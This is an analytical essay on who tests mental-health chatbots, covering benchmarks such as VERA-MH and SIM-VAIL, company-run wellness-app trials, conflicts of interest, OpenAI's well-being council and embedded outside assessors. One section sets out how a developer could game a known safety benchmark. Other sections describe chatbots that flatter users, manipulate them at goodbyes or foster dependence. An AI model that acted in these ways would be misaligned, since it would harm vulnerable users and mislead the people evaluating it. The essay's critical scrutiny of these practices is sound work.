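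The harms that VERA-MH omits are the ones most closely tied to revenue. A companion app can give a suicidal user a crisis number at almost no cost, but it might lose renewals if it stopped pressuring users to stay. Spring Health is paid by employers and has little to gain from long conversations, so its choice of topic probably reflects clinical priorities. A companion app could still score very well on VERA-MH while using every tactic in the goodbye audit.

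### How to tune a chatbot to a known test

A company that knows a test in advance can improve its chatbot's score without a matching improvement in safety. With VERA-MH, it could simulate thousands of conversations with the 100 public personas and train its chatbot on the best replies. It could also copy the judge's questions into the chatbot's standing instructions. Each test generates new conversations, which stops a chatbot from memorising exact answers, but the personas and questions stay the same.

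A company could also raise its published score by running the test repeatedly and reporting only the best result. If a chatbot's score averages 78 and varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs would be about 81 on average. At $220 each, those runs would cost $2,200. The company could also try different models as the simulated user and judge, and report the combination that scores highest.

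Belli and colleagues warn that developers could overfit to the fixed personas. They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model for the test or select favourable results unless an independent party checks the version and settings. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Working towards a test can also be what its designers want. Spring Health says it raised its score from 76 to 82 by giving users better support between detecting a risk and handing them to a clinician. If members in distress now get that support, the benchmark has served its purpose. But a chatbot could gain the same six points by learning phrases that the judge scores highly. An outside organisation could distinguish the two by testing the product on personas and questions the company has never seen, but Mathew reports no such check.

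A company can benefit from its own test without gaming it. Spring Health's chief executive, April Koh, said that the lack of a benchmark had been an early barrier to developing AI on the company's platform. The benchmark and the product therefore reflect the same company's ideas about good care. A product built this way will tend to do well on the problems its makers thought of, and the test will tend to miss any others.

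### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI published its own definitions in October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model. It grouped its target problems into psychosis, mania and similar conditions; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI. The last category is broader than anything in VERA-MH. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental-health experts helped with the update. Clinicians also helped define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI scored the answers against policies it had set itself.

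The table combines OpenAI's estimates of how many users are affected, reported by The Star (2025), with OpenAI's test scores from Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The numbers of people are approximate and follow from Bentley and colleagues' figure of 1.2 million users a week for suicidal planning or intent.

| Category | Share of weekly users | People per week | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard, before | After |
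|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

These small percentages represent large numbers of people, and they depend heavily on OpenAI's definitions. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening instead of phoning a friend might count as emotionally reliant under one reasonable definition and not under another. A looser definition could produce a much larger figure, and only OpenAI has the conversations needed to recount under a different definition.

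Automated graders produced the test scores, which measure how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's policies. OpenAI says it built its new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled poorly. That is a sensible way to find faults, but it gives the old model a low score by design. A rise from 27% to 92% therefore doesn't mean ordinary users saw an improvement of that size.

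Human experts found a smaller improvement than the automated scores suggest. The Star reports that the experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. The automated scores imply that failures fell by 61% to 94% compared with the previous version of GPT-5. These results don't contradict each other, because they compare the new model with different older models and may cover different conversations. The experts' figures are the safer guide to how much clinicians thought the replies had improved.

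Outsiders can inspect VERA-MH, but not these tests. When OpenAI reported results from the same series for its next model, the software developer Simon Willison complained that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests covered beyond category names such as "mental health" and "emotional reliance".

OpenAI deserves some credit for treating emotional reliance as a safety problem, since a company that cared only about return visits would have had little reason to test for it. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance rules out any profitable chatbot behaviour.

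In a later update, OpenAI described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge", and said that its work on this covered only self-harm and harm to others. It also reported that in everyday chats users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the new safety feature. This is reassuring about the feature's side effects, but it also shows that OpenAI still checks whether users like a safety measure. The decision will be harder when a measure makes people safer but they like it less.

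### How independent are the outside tests?

The most thorough outside test so far appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which covers much of what VERA-MH leaves out. The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance, closeness to the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

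An automated judge scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including sycophancy, emotional manipulation and encouraging dependence. Concerning behaviour was common, though newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company. It increased as conversations went on, especially early and sharply when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or glorify their condition. The researchers call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which ordinary support reinforces the user's particular problem, as reassurance can reinforce a compulsion.

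The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies improved by an average of only 0.41 points on the ten-point scale, but the effect lasted for at least five more turns. A company could use that result directly, for example by checking replies before it sends them.

SIM-VAIL is a stress test whose simulated users had instructions to draw out unsafe replies. Its results therefore do not show how often ordinary users meet such replies, as the University of Oxford stressed when announcing the study. Ten turns are also far too few to show dependence forming over weeks. The researchers tested the underlying models, without the extra instructions, safety filters and memory that a company may add to its app.

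The automated judge's agreement with doctors was modest. Twenty-seven doctors rated single exchanges, and their ratings of concern correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with one another's, where 1 would be perfect. Few had declared a speciality, and none had declared psychiatry. VERA-MH's 0.77 is a different statistic on a different task, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that some of VERA-MH's consistency comes from its detailed questions and from clinicians who trained together.

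Using one company's models to run the test could also have introduced bias. Anthropic's models played the users and judged the conversations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) average score, 1.02. The next best was GPT-5, at 3.02. When the researchers repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's original score. They also had GPT-5.2 rescore every chatbot's conversations, and its scores correlated at 0.91 with the original judge's, so the choice of judge seems to have made little difference. However, they did not retest the other chatbots with a different simulated user.

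SIM-VAIL's funding is less independent than its academic setting suggests. The preprint of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) lists funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings. The senior researcher, Matthew Nour, works for Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock. The lead researcher, Veith Weilnhammer, is a paid consultant for Microsoft AI.

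Microsoft makes Copilot, a general assistant that people also use for emotional support. The study, which had Microsoft funding and staff, tested nine chatbots, including several from Microsoft's competitors, but not Copilot. There may be an innocent reason for this, since the researchers accessed the models through a developer service rather than consumer apps. They also declared their interests and released the conversations and scores, and nothing in the results suggests that Microsoft influenced them. Still, the study shows how hard it is to find researchers with the right skills and no commercial ties.

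Some outside tests examine a finished product. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They found that it triggered crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Their study came out on 23 February, which shows that an outside team can sometimes work quickly enough to be useful.

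### The case for company-written tests

Companies have some good reasons to write safety tests, including their expertise. Spring Health could assign clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience to rate conversations as part of their jobs. SIM-VAIL's researchers had to recruit doctors through an online platform and pay them $65 a session.

Access to data is another advantage. Only OpenAI could have estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis, because only OpenAI has their conversations. Simulated users can't provide a good estimate, because researchers decide in advance how many of them will be ill. OpenAI chose to publish its figures, which have helped outsiders understand the scale of the problem.

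Companies can also publish test results faster than journals. Spring Health published its concept paper in October 2025, invited public comments, increased the personas from 10 to 100 and had results for models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 by May 2026. SIM-VAIL's peer-reviewed results came out three months later and covered older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Results for models few people still use are of limited help to someone choosing a chatbot today.

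The best argument for VERA-MH is its open code. Most of the criticisms above rely on material Spring Health published, including the harmful replies the judge missed and the ways a developer could cheat. An academic or a rival company can run the same test, change the judge or add personas. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine its tests, though their content may be better.

Open code lets people check the questions a company chose to ask, but someone still has to notice which questions are missing and pay to add them. A module on dependence would need new personas, conversations spread over simulated weeks, and clinicians willing to say when attachment becomes unhealthy. The companies with the most relevant data would also have the most to lose from a strict threshold.

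## Who produces the evidence that wellness apps help?

A chatbot can pass a safety test without helping anyone, so a company that wants to say its app helps people needs a trial. Often nobody else has much reason to run one. Flourish, the wellness app that gave no manipulative replies in the goodbye audit, has published a fairly careful trial, but three of the six authors have ties to the company.

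### What the Flourish trial found

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges to the Flourish app or a waiting list for six weeks in autumn 2024. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, talks briefly with users about their mood and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. The researchers asked students in the app group to use it at least two days a week.

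By the sixth week, self-reported positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher in the app group than in the waiting-list group, which puts the average app user above about 63% of people on the waiting list. Belonging and resilience also improved slightly more with the app. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but a little faster among app users. Without a control group, the company could have credited the app with the whole fall.

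The trial found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings. Cachia and colleagues plausibly suggest that this was because the students were mostly well to begin with and used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week. The trial could also have missed a small benefit, since only about 350 students completed the final survey.

The positive results are fairly fragile. Researchers usually call a result significant if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large. The six main outcomes that passed this test had probabilities between 2% and 5%, and the team did not adjust for having tested 12 outcomes. If the app did nothing, we would expect fewer than one of the 12 to pass, so six is encouraging. But the measures overlap, because a student having a good week will probably answer all of them more cheerfully. A strict correction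 for 12 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.4%, and none of the six would pass.

The abstract also lists closeness to the community among the significant gains. In the results section, that outcome narrowly missed significance, at 7%.

### One small company, several endorsements

Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao are employees and directors of Flourish Science, the company behind the app. Julian De Freitas advises the company and holds shares in it. The other three authors, who declare no conflicts, led recruitment and data collection. The team also registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code. These precautions make it harder to distort the results, but they don't stop a company from choosing a favourable question.

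De Freitas also led the goodbye audit. The trial paper lists his shares, but the audit's August 2025 working paper lists only Harvard Business School funding, as does the funding note at the front of the October revision. The trial paper doesn't give the date he acquired the shares, so he may not have held them when he ran the audit. A financial tie doesn't show that the result is wrong, and anyone can check it by repeating the test on Sunnie with a few hundred goodbyes.

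The tie matters more for the decision to include Flourish at all. De Freitas and colleagues describe the six apps they audited as the most downloaded AI companions. In May 2026, Flourish Science reported more than 10,000 monthly users, while Character.AI has reported about 20 million. Downloads and monthly users are different measures, but Flourish seems very unlikely to have been among the six most popular apps. Being the one clean app beside five much larger ones is valuable publicity for a small company.

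The audit found no manipulative goodbyes, but it covered only what Sunnie said when users left. Flourish also awards badges, counts streaks and sends daily reminders to users who opt in, much as some companion apps give daily rewards. A reminder can help someone keep up a journal they wanted to write, and the streak counter is "continuously increasing", which may mean that missing a day does not reset it. Still, these features encourage people to come back, and a count of manipulative goodbyes would not include them.

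In the same May 2026 press release, Flourish Science said its safety layer "received the highest rating" on VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-risk benchmark. The company gave no score and did not explain whether "highest" meant better than every competitor or in the top category. De Freitas advises on VERA-MH, and one of the researchers who validated the benchmark is a paid consultant to Flourish Science. Such overlaps can arise unplanned in a small field, but a university choosing an app might wrongly count a trial, an audit and a benchmark result as three independent endorsements.

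The company also claims in the release that large randomised trials of Flourish demonstrated "reductions in depression and anxiety symptoms". The trial of 486 students did not find these reductions. The company may mean another trial, but the release does not name one.

### What a trial's design can hide

A student in the app group may think about her mood every evening and know that the researchers hope she will improve. She may then report feeling better even if Sunnie's advice is useless, and a paper diary might have helped her just as much. Students on the waiting list get none of this attention, and some may be disappointed or delay seeking other help because they expect to get the app later. In a waiting-list trial, all of these differences count as benefits of the app.

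Cachia and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out this explanation. They point out that 58% of students described better overall well-being when asked what using the app was like, but we can't use those comments to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of taking part. Giving the control group a diary, or the same app without Sunnie, would have been a harder test.

The choice of outcomes matters too. People in the three-week sycophancy trial felt better after talking to a flattering chatbot, but were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Positive feelings are therefore a weak sign that a chatbot is good for someone. There is no evidence that Sunnie flatters students, and the gains in belonging suggest the opposite effect on their social lives, since the app encourages them to spend time with others. But the measures listed in the paper do not include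 emotional dependence on the chatbot, so the Sunnie trial can't show whether some students came to rely on it.

Usage figures can also be misleading. Cachia and colleagues report that students used the app 3.49 days a week on average, "exceeding the twice-per-week requirement" and reflecting its "intrinsic appeal". But their averages for each two-week period come to about 2.7 days a week, and only 43% of students used the app at least twice a week throughout. Students copied their usage figures from the app into a survey.

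The researchers chose not to collect usage records from the company's servers, citing privacy and the difficulty of getting approval from several institutions. Students earning course credit may well have needed extra protection. But De Freitas's team searched 20,810 Flourish conversations for goodbyes before running the goodbye audit, so the company can share detailed records with researchers in some circumstances. With such records from the trial, outsiders could check whether heavy users improved more than others or got worse.

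Confusing use with benefit is an old problem in this field. In a 2018 study of Wysa by Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian, depression scores improved more among 108 heavier users than among 21 lighter users. Two of the three worked for Wysa's maker. The app may have helped the heavier users, or people who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep using it. A company that reports outcomes only for its regular users has the same problem, because most people who found the app useless will have left.

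### Does it matter who pays?

Company staff have been testing their own mental-health chatbots for about a decade. In a well-known 2017 trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave 70 young adults either the chatbot Woebot or an e-book about depression for two weeks. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. The Woebot group had a larger drop in depression than the e-book group, but not in anxiety. An e-book is a better comparison than a waiting list, but it doesn't control for the effect of daily check-ins.

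Medicine has much more evidence on whether such ties affect results. The standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It pooled comparisons of company-funded and other studies of drugs and medical devices. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 60 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, we would expect about 80 of 100 company-funded ones to do so.

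Company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual quality measures, and better on blinding, so poor methods did not explain the gap. Companies may get better results by choosing weaker comparisons, measuring more favourable outcomes, or leaving disappointing studies unpublished. They may also fund trials mainly when they have good reason to think a product works, which would produce some of the gap without bias.

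The reviewers also found that conclusions agreed less with results in company-funded studies. The Flourish abstract is a minor example, since it presents a result that missed statistical significance as a significant gain.

Applying the Cochrane figures to wellness apps is a guess. Drug companies usually need trials to get a product approved, while a wellness company can sell its app without any. Drug companies can also give the control group a dummy pill, but people in an app trial know whether they have the app. Both differences seem likely to leave more room for bias, though the figures can't show how much. They are also averages over many studies, so they can't show whether any one trial is wrong.

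Companies can also pay for research they do not run. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent projects and attracted more than 1,000 applications. The money is useful because the field has little funding. But OpenAI's own experts reviewed the proposals, so the company influenced which questions outsiders could afford to study, even if it had no control over their findings.

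### An independent trial in Mexico

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested a commercial app, Mindsurf, on 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Mindsurf combines a mood diary and guided exercises with a chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. All three researchers are economists at the University of Texas at Austin and declare no conflicts of interest. The Agency Fund, a philanthropic organisation, supported the research.

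Over six months, women offered the app improved by 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Half of them had at least moderate depression during the follow-up, compared with 62% of the control group. Severe depression and severe anxiety also became less common, though a few women could still have got worse. The women offered the app were also more likely to see a human therapist. The researchers had asked outside experts to predict the results, and the experts expected an effect less than half as large.

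| | Flourish trial | Mindsurf trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 US students | 1,964 Mexican women in distress |
| Length | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| Control group | Waiting list | App offered after six months |
| Declared ties to the company | Three of six authors | None |
| Source of usage figures | Students' own reports | App records |
| Effect on depression | None detected | Moderate or worse: 50%, against 62% in the control group |

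The independent trial found the larger benefit, the opposite of what we would expect from sponsorship bias. This is only weak evidence against such bias, because the trials studied different groups, and distressed women had more room to improve than ordinary students. But it does show that doubts about company-run research are not a reason to assume the apps don't work.

The trial was not fully independent, because the researchers relied on the app for their usage data. They also offered premium access, but neither the paper's description of this access nor its funding note makes clear whether Mindsurf's maker donated it or the researchers bought it. The trial's public entry (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025, *Digital Mental Health Care*) does not settle the question, because its list of sponsors and partners is not public. The entry lists the same four primary outcomes that the researchers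 later reported, so it is unlikely that they tried many measures and selected those with the best results.

Mindsurf's control group was also waiting for the app, so the trial shares Flourish's main weakness. The researchers did test whether the women were trying to please them. They told a random subset the study's main hypothesis, and this did not increase the effects. That is good evidence against people-pleasing, but any app that prompted the women to reflect might also have helped them.

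Independent researchers can be too optimistic as well. Angelucci and colleagues estimate that the app's benefits could be worth 400 times its cost, but that figure depends on valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000, several times Mexico's average annual income. The ratio falls to about 65 if we include their estimate of the cost of the women's extra therapy. Even counting only reduced absence from work, they estimate that the benefits would be nearly six times the app's cost.

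The study's data on app use may matter more to companies than the average benefit. In the first week, 82% of the women offered the app used it, but by week 26 only 10% did. Total use averaged about four hours. The mental-health gains still lasted, and the women who improved most were not the ones who used the app most. The researchers gave a random half of the app group six months of access instead of three. Those women used the app 39% more but did not benefit more.

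If most of the benefit comes in the first few weeks, users may soon no longer need the app. A company that charges by the month then has a financial reason to keep them coming back, even if that does them no further good. The Mindsurf researchers similarly warn that companies which rely on subscriptions may supply too little of this kind of product. Mindsurf sells mainly to institutions, which may weaken its incentive to hold on to individual users.

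### The critics have interests too

Groups other than companies also have a stake in the results. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended, according to *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026). The title of the coalition's press release, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026), presents research and policy as a joint project.

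The most detailed account of the conference is SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post that draws on the coalition's documents. It lists seven research priorities, including mental illness, relationships, dependence and child development. The coalition plans to help researchers and non-profit policy groups with funding and publicity. Its literature review describes itself as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy".

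Several of the coalition's backers had taken positions before this research began. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced the launch in February under the coalition's earlier name, the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, and said it was working to pass laws to protect children from AI. The other supporters it named included the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation. Both have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, as has the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the October conference. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which also sent representatives, is a law firm that sues technology companies on behalf of families, so it has a direct financial interest in evidence of harm.

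Advocacy groups may also find it easier to raise money and get laws passed when research findings are alarming. Like the companies' conflict of interest, this one does not show that the research is wrong. Companies have little reason to look for harms that would drive customers away, so much of the research on these harms might not happen without funding from advocacy groups.

The coalition's methods deserve the same scrutiny as Flourish's. Fairplay's announcement invited adults to submit their stories if they or someone they knew had changed significantly in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. Such stories can reveal unexpected kinds of harm, but they can't show how common the harm is, because people whose chatbot did them no harm have no reason to reply. Similarly, a collection of grateful app reviews can't show how often an app helps, because it leaves out the users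 who didn't benefit.

Company records could help settle some of these disputes. In written answers to the US Senate in 2025, Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the university and one of the coalition's backers, asked for access to them. He wanted large, anonymised sets of conversations that would show how chatbots respond to distress and how engagement changes over time. Outsiders could use such data to check a company's claims that its app helps and to find out whether the harms that worry the coalition are common.

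## What can clinical advisers change?

Clinicians who advise a company may see the kind of records that Prinstein and other outsiders can only ask for. They may also see a product while the company can still change it. Their ability to act on what they learn depends on the powers the company gives them and on how easily it can replace them.

### What a company can give its advisers

Suppose a company plans to have its companion app send users a sad message from their character whenever they stay away for three days. Advisers who see the idea early can suggest a neutral reminder or no message at all, but if they first see it a week before launch, they can do little except object, because the company has already paid for the work and may have announced it.

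The advisers would also need data. An A/B test could show how many people came back after the message, and how many switched off notifications, deleted the app or complained. If the company picks which figures to share, it can report the returns and leave out the complaints. Advisers are more independent when they can ask for data the company hasn't offered.

If the council votes, the company can't describe a five-to-three split as broad support, but it can ignore the result unless it has agreed in advance to follow it. A veto would let advisers stop even a determined chief executive, but a company that has to obey its advisers will probably choose people who rarely object. Advisers with a veto also share responsibility for whatever the company releases, which may make them too cautious about features that would help people.

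The right to publish is easier for a company to accept because it can still launch the sad message, though it may have to explain to users and journalists why it ignored its own experts. Publishing also protects the advisers, whose names otherwise stay attached to a product they opposed. But companies tend to be less candid with people who can write about what they see. One compromise is to let the company remove trade secrets, but not conclusions, from what the advisers publish.

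An adviser whom the company can dismiss at any time has a reason to keep her objections mild. A fixed term helps, but she may still hold back if she hopes to be reappointed, so one long, non-renewable term protects her better.

Advisers who work for free may not have time to read much. A flat fee pays for their time without depending on what they advise, though they may still want to keep being paid. Shares are worse because they give an adviser much the same conflict of interest as the company. If she owns $50,000 of shares and her objection stops a feature that would have raised their value by 10%, she gives up a $5,000 gain.

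### OpenAI's council

OpenAI announced an eight-member council on 14 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members would advise the company, pose questions and "help define what healthy interactions with AI should look like". They include David Mohr, who studies how technology can treat depression and anxiety, and David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media. Another member, the psychologist Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, co-founded a company that develops digital games for mental health, so she has her own commercial interest in the wider field.

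OpenAI picked the members and had already been consulting many of them informally. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician and foundation president, had earlier advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit. Choosing advisers this way is normal, but it favours people the company already finds easy to work with.

In its announcement, the company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on how AI should behave in sensitive situations. It also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council has no veto. The company did not disclose in the announcement whether members are paid, how long they serve, whether they vote or whether they may publish their advice.

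By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed only six members. Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, was among the original members no longer listed. He may have left for an ordinary reason, such as a lack of time, but the page doesn't mention any departures. Without published terms, outsiders can't tell a planned departure from a resignation or a dismissal.

The first criticism came on launch day, when Ars Technica published *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) explained that the omission stood out because a court case had already linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

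A separate group of clinicians, drawn from what OpenAI calls its Global Physician Network, partly made up for the council's lack of a suicide-prevention specialist. These clinicians, whose expertise included psychiatry and crisis intervention, were helping to shape and test ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. But the council was to advise on OpenAI's broader approach to well-being, which could include whether to build a feature that might deepen users' attachment, so a suicide-prevention specialist would have been useful there too.

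OpenAI's main example of the council members' influence is from before the council was formally set up. The company had asked some of them which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback made the messages to parents more caring and respectful. That probably helped some families, but changing the tone of a message costs a company almost nothing.

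### The dispute over sexual chat

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. If so, the council probably had no warning either.

When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, describes his tone as defiant. But adults can buy erotic novels, and expertise in psychological harm doesn't settle what adults should be free to do. A company can therefore have a principled reason to reject clinical advice. OpenAI also had a financial reason. The Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase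 growth and revenue.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode", and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. The council had no suicide-prevention specialist, but one member pointed to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the members that it planned to go ahead anyway.

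The Journal reported that OpenAI's age-detection system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which is good evidence for the worry about minors. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate could mean the system treats as many as 12 million of them as adults, though many would never try to start a sexual chat. OpenAI responded that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

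The council also worried that erotica would make adults dependent, a risk the 12% figure does not measure. Some OpenAI employees shared that concern and warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and damage to users' real relationships. OpenAI planned to train its models to discourage exclusive emotional dependence and to study the long-term effects, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*.

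OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed it in early March, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". The Decoder reported that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay, and that OpenAI still intended to release the feature.

Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this and again said it was because of a shift to other products, according to TechSpot. It gave the same reason for shutting down its video app, Sora, that week. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. The plan was still on hold in September, when *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção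 de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from Brazil's Crítica, found no launch date and ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests.

Reports differ on how much the council influenced OpenAI's decision to drop the plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) names advisers among those whose resistance led to the decision, and Outlook Business connects the earlier delay with their warnings. Android Authority mentions only internal scrutiny and investors. The council's objection was not enough on its own, since OpenAI heard it in January and kept going. It may have helped later, when investors were uneasy, the age checks were failing and the company was cutting other projects. OpenAI's wish to study attachment may reflect the council's warnings, but its own staff had warned about attachment too.

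Without the Journal's reporting, the public might never have known that the council objected. Someone who read only the October announcement could reasonably have assumed that eight experts in well-being were comfortable with adult mode.

### Advisers at Spring Health and Flourish

The council that Spring Health supports has the narrower task of refining and launching VERA-MH, the suicide-risk benchmark. Its academic members include John Krystal, a Yale psychiatrist; Nina Vasan, who runs a mental-health innovation lab at Stanford; and Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who created the therapy chatbot Therabot. Because Jacobson has built the kind of product the benchmark tests, he has rare expertise and also a stake in how strict the standard is.

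The other five members are executives at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Kaiser Permanente, UnitedHealthcare and Evernorth. They may judge the chatbots strictly, because their organisations' staff or patients could use them. But some of these companies also sell technology or health services, so they may not be neutral about the rules for AI in mental health.

Spring Health did not disclose in the announcement who appointed the council's members, whether it pays them or how long they serve. Anyone can inspect the benchmark, but readers can't tell which parts the council changed or whether the company rejected any of its advice.

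Flourish's best-documented adviser is Julian De Freitas, who led the goodbye audit and also sits on Spring Health's council. He holds shares in Flourish Science, so he could lose money by publishing a bad result for its app, a problem that a flat fee would not have created.

### Outside assessors who can publish

In late 2026, two large AI companies began letting embedded assessors examine their internal systems and publish what they find. These assessors are researchers from other organisations who work inside a company for a time. Neither council is known to have these rights.

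Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company being evaluated, a criterion De Freitas would not meet at Flourish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

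The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks later and showed how much that exception can matter. The evaluators examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could share their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

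METR could at least tell readers this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, though they can't check the conclusions themselves. With the same rights, the advisers in the earlier example could write that they had opposed the sad message and that the company had removed the figures behind their view. Users would learn a good deal from that, even without the figures.

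OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project in which the nonprofit research lab will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

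OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disagreements to that committee.

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the organisation's announcement does not cover the point.

| | OpenAI's well-being council | Council supported by Spring Health | Transluce's project at OpenAI |
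|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval |
| Pay | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Length of service | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Six weeks |
| Access | Meetings with staff; other access not disclosed | Not disclosed | Selected models, internal tests and transcripts |
| Veto over a product | No | Not disclosed | None in the published terms |
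| Right to publish | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, subject to redactions |

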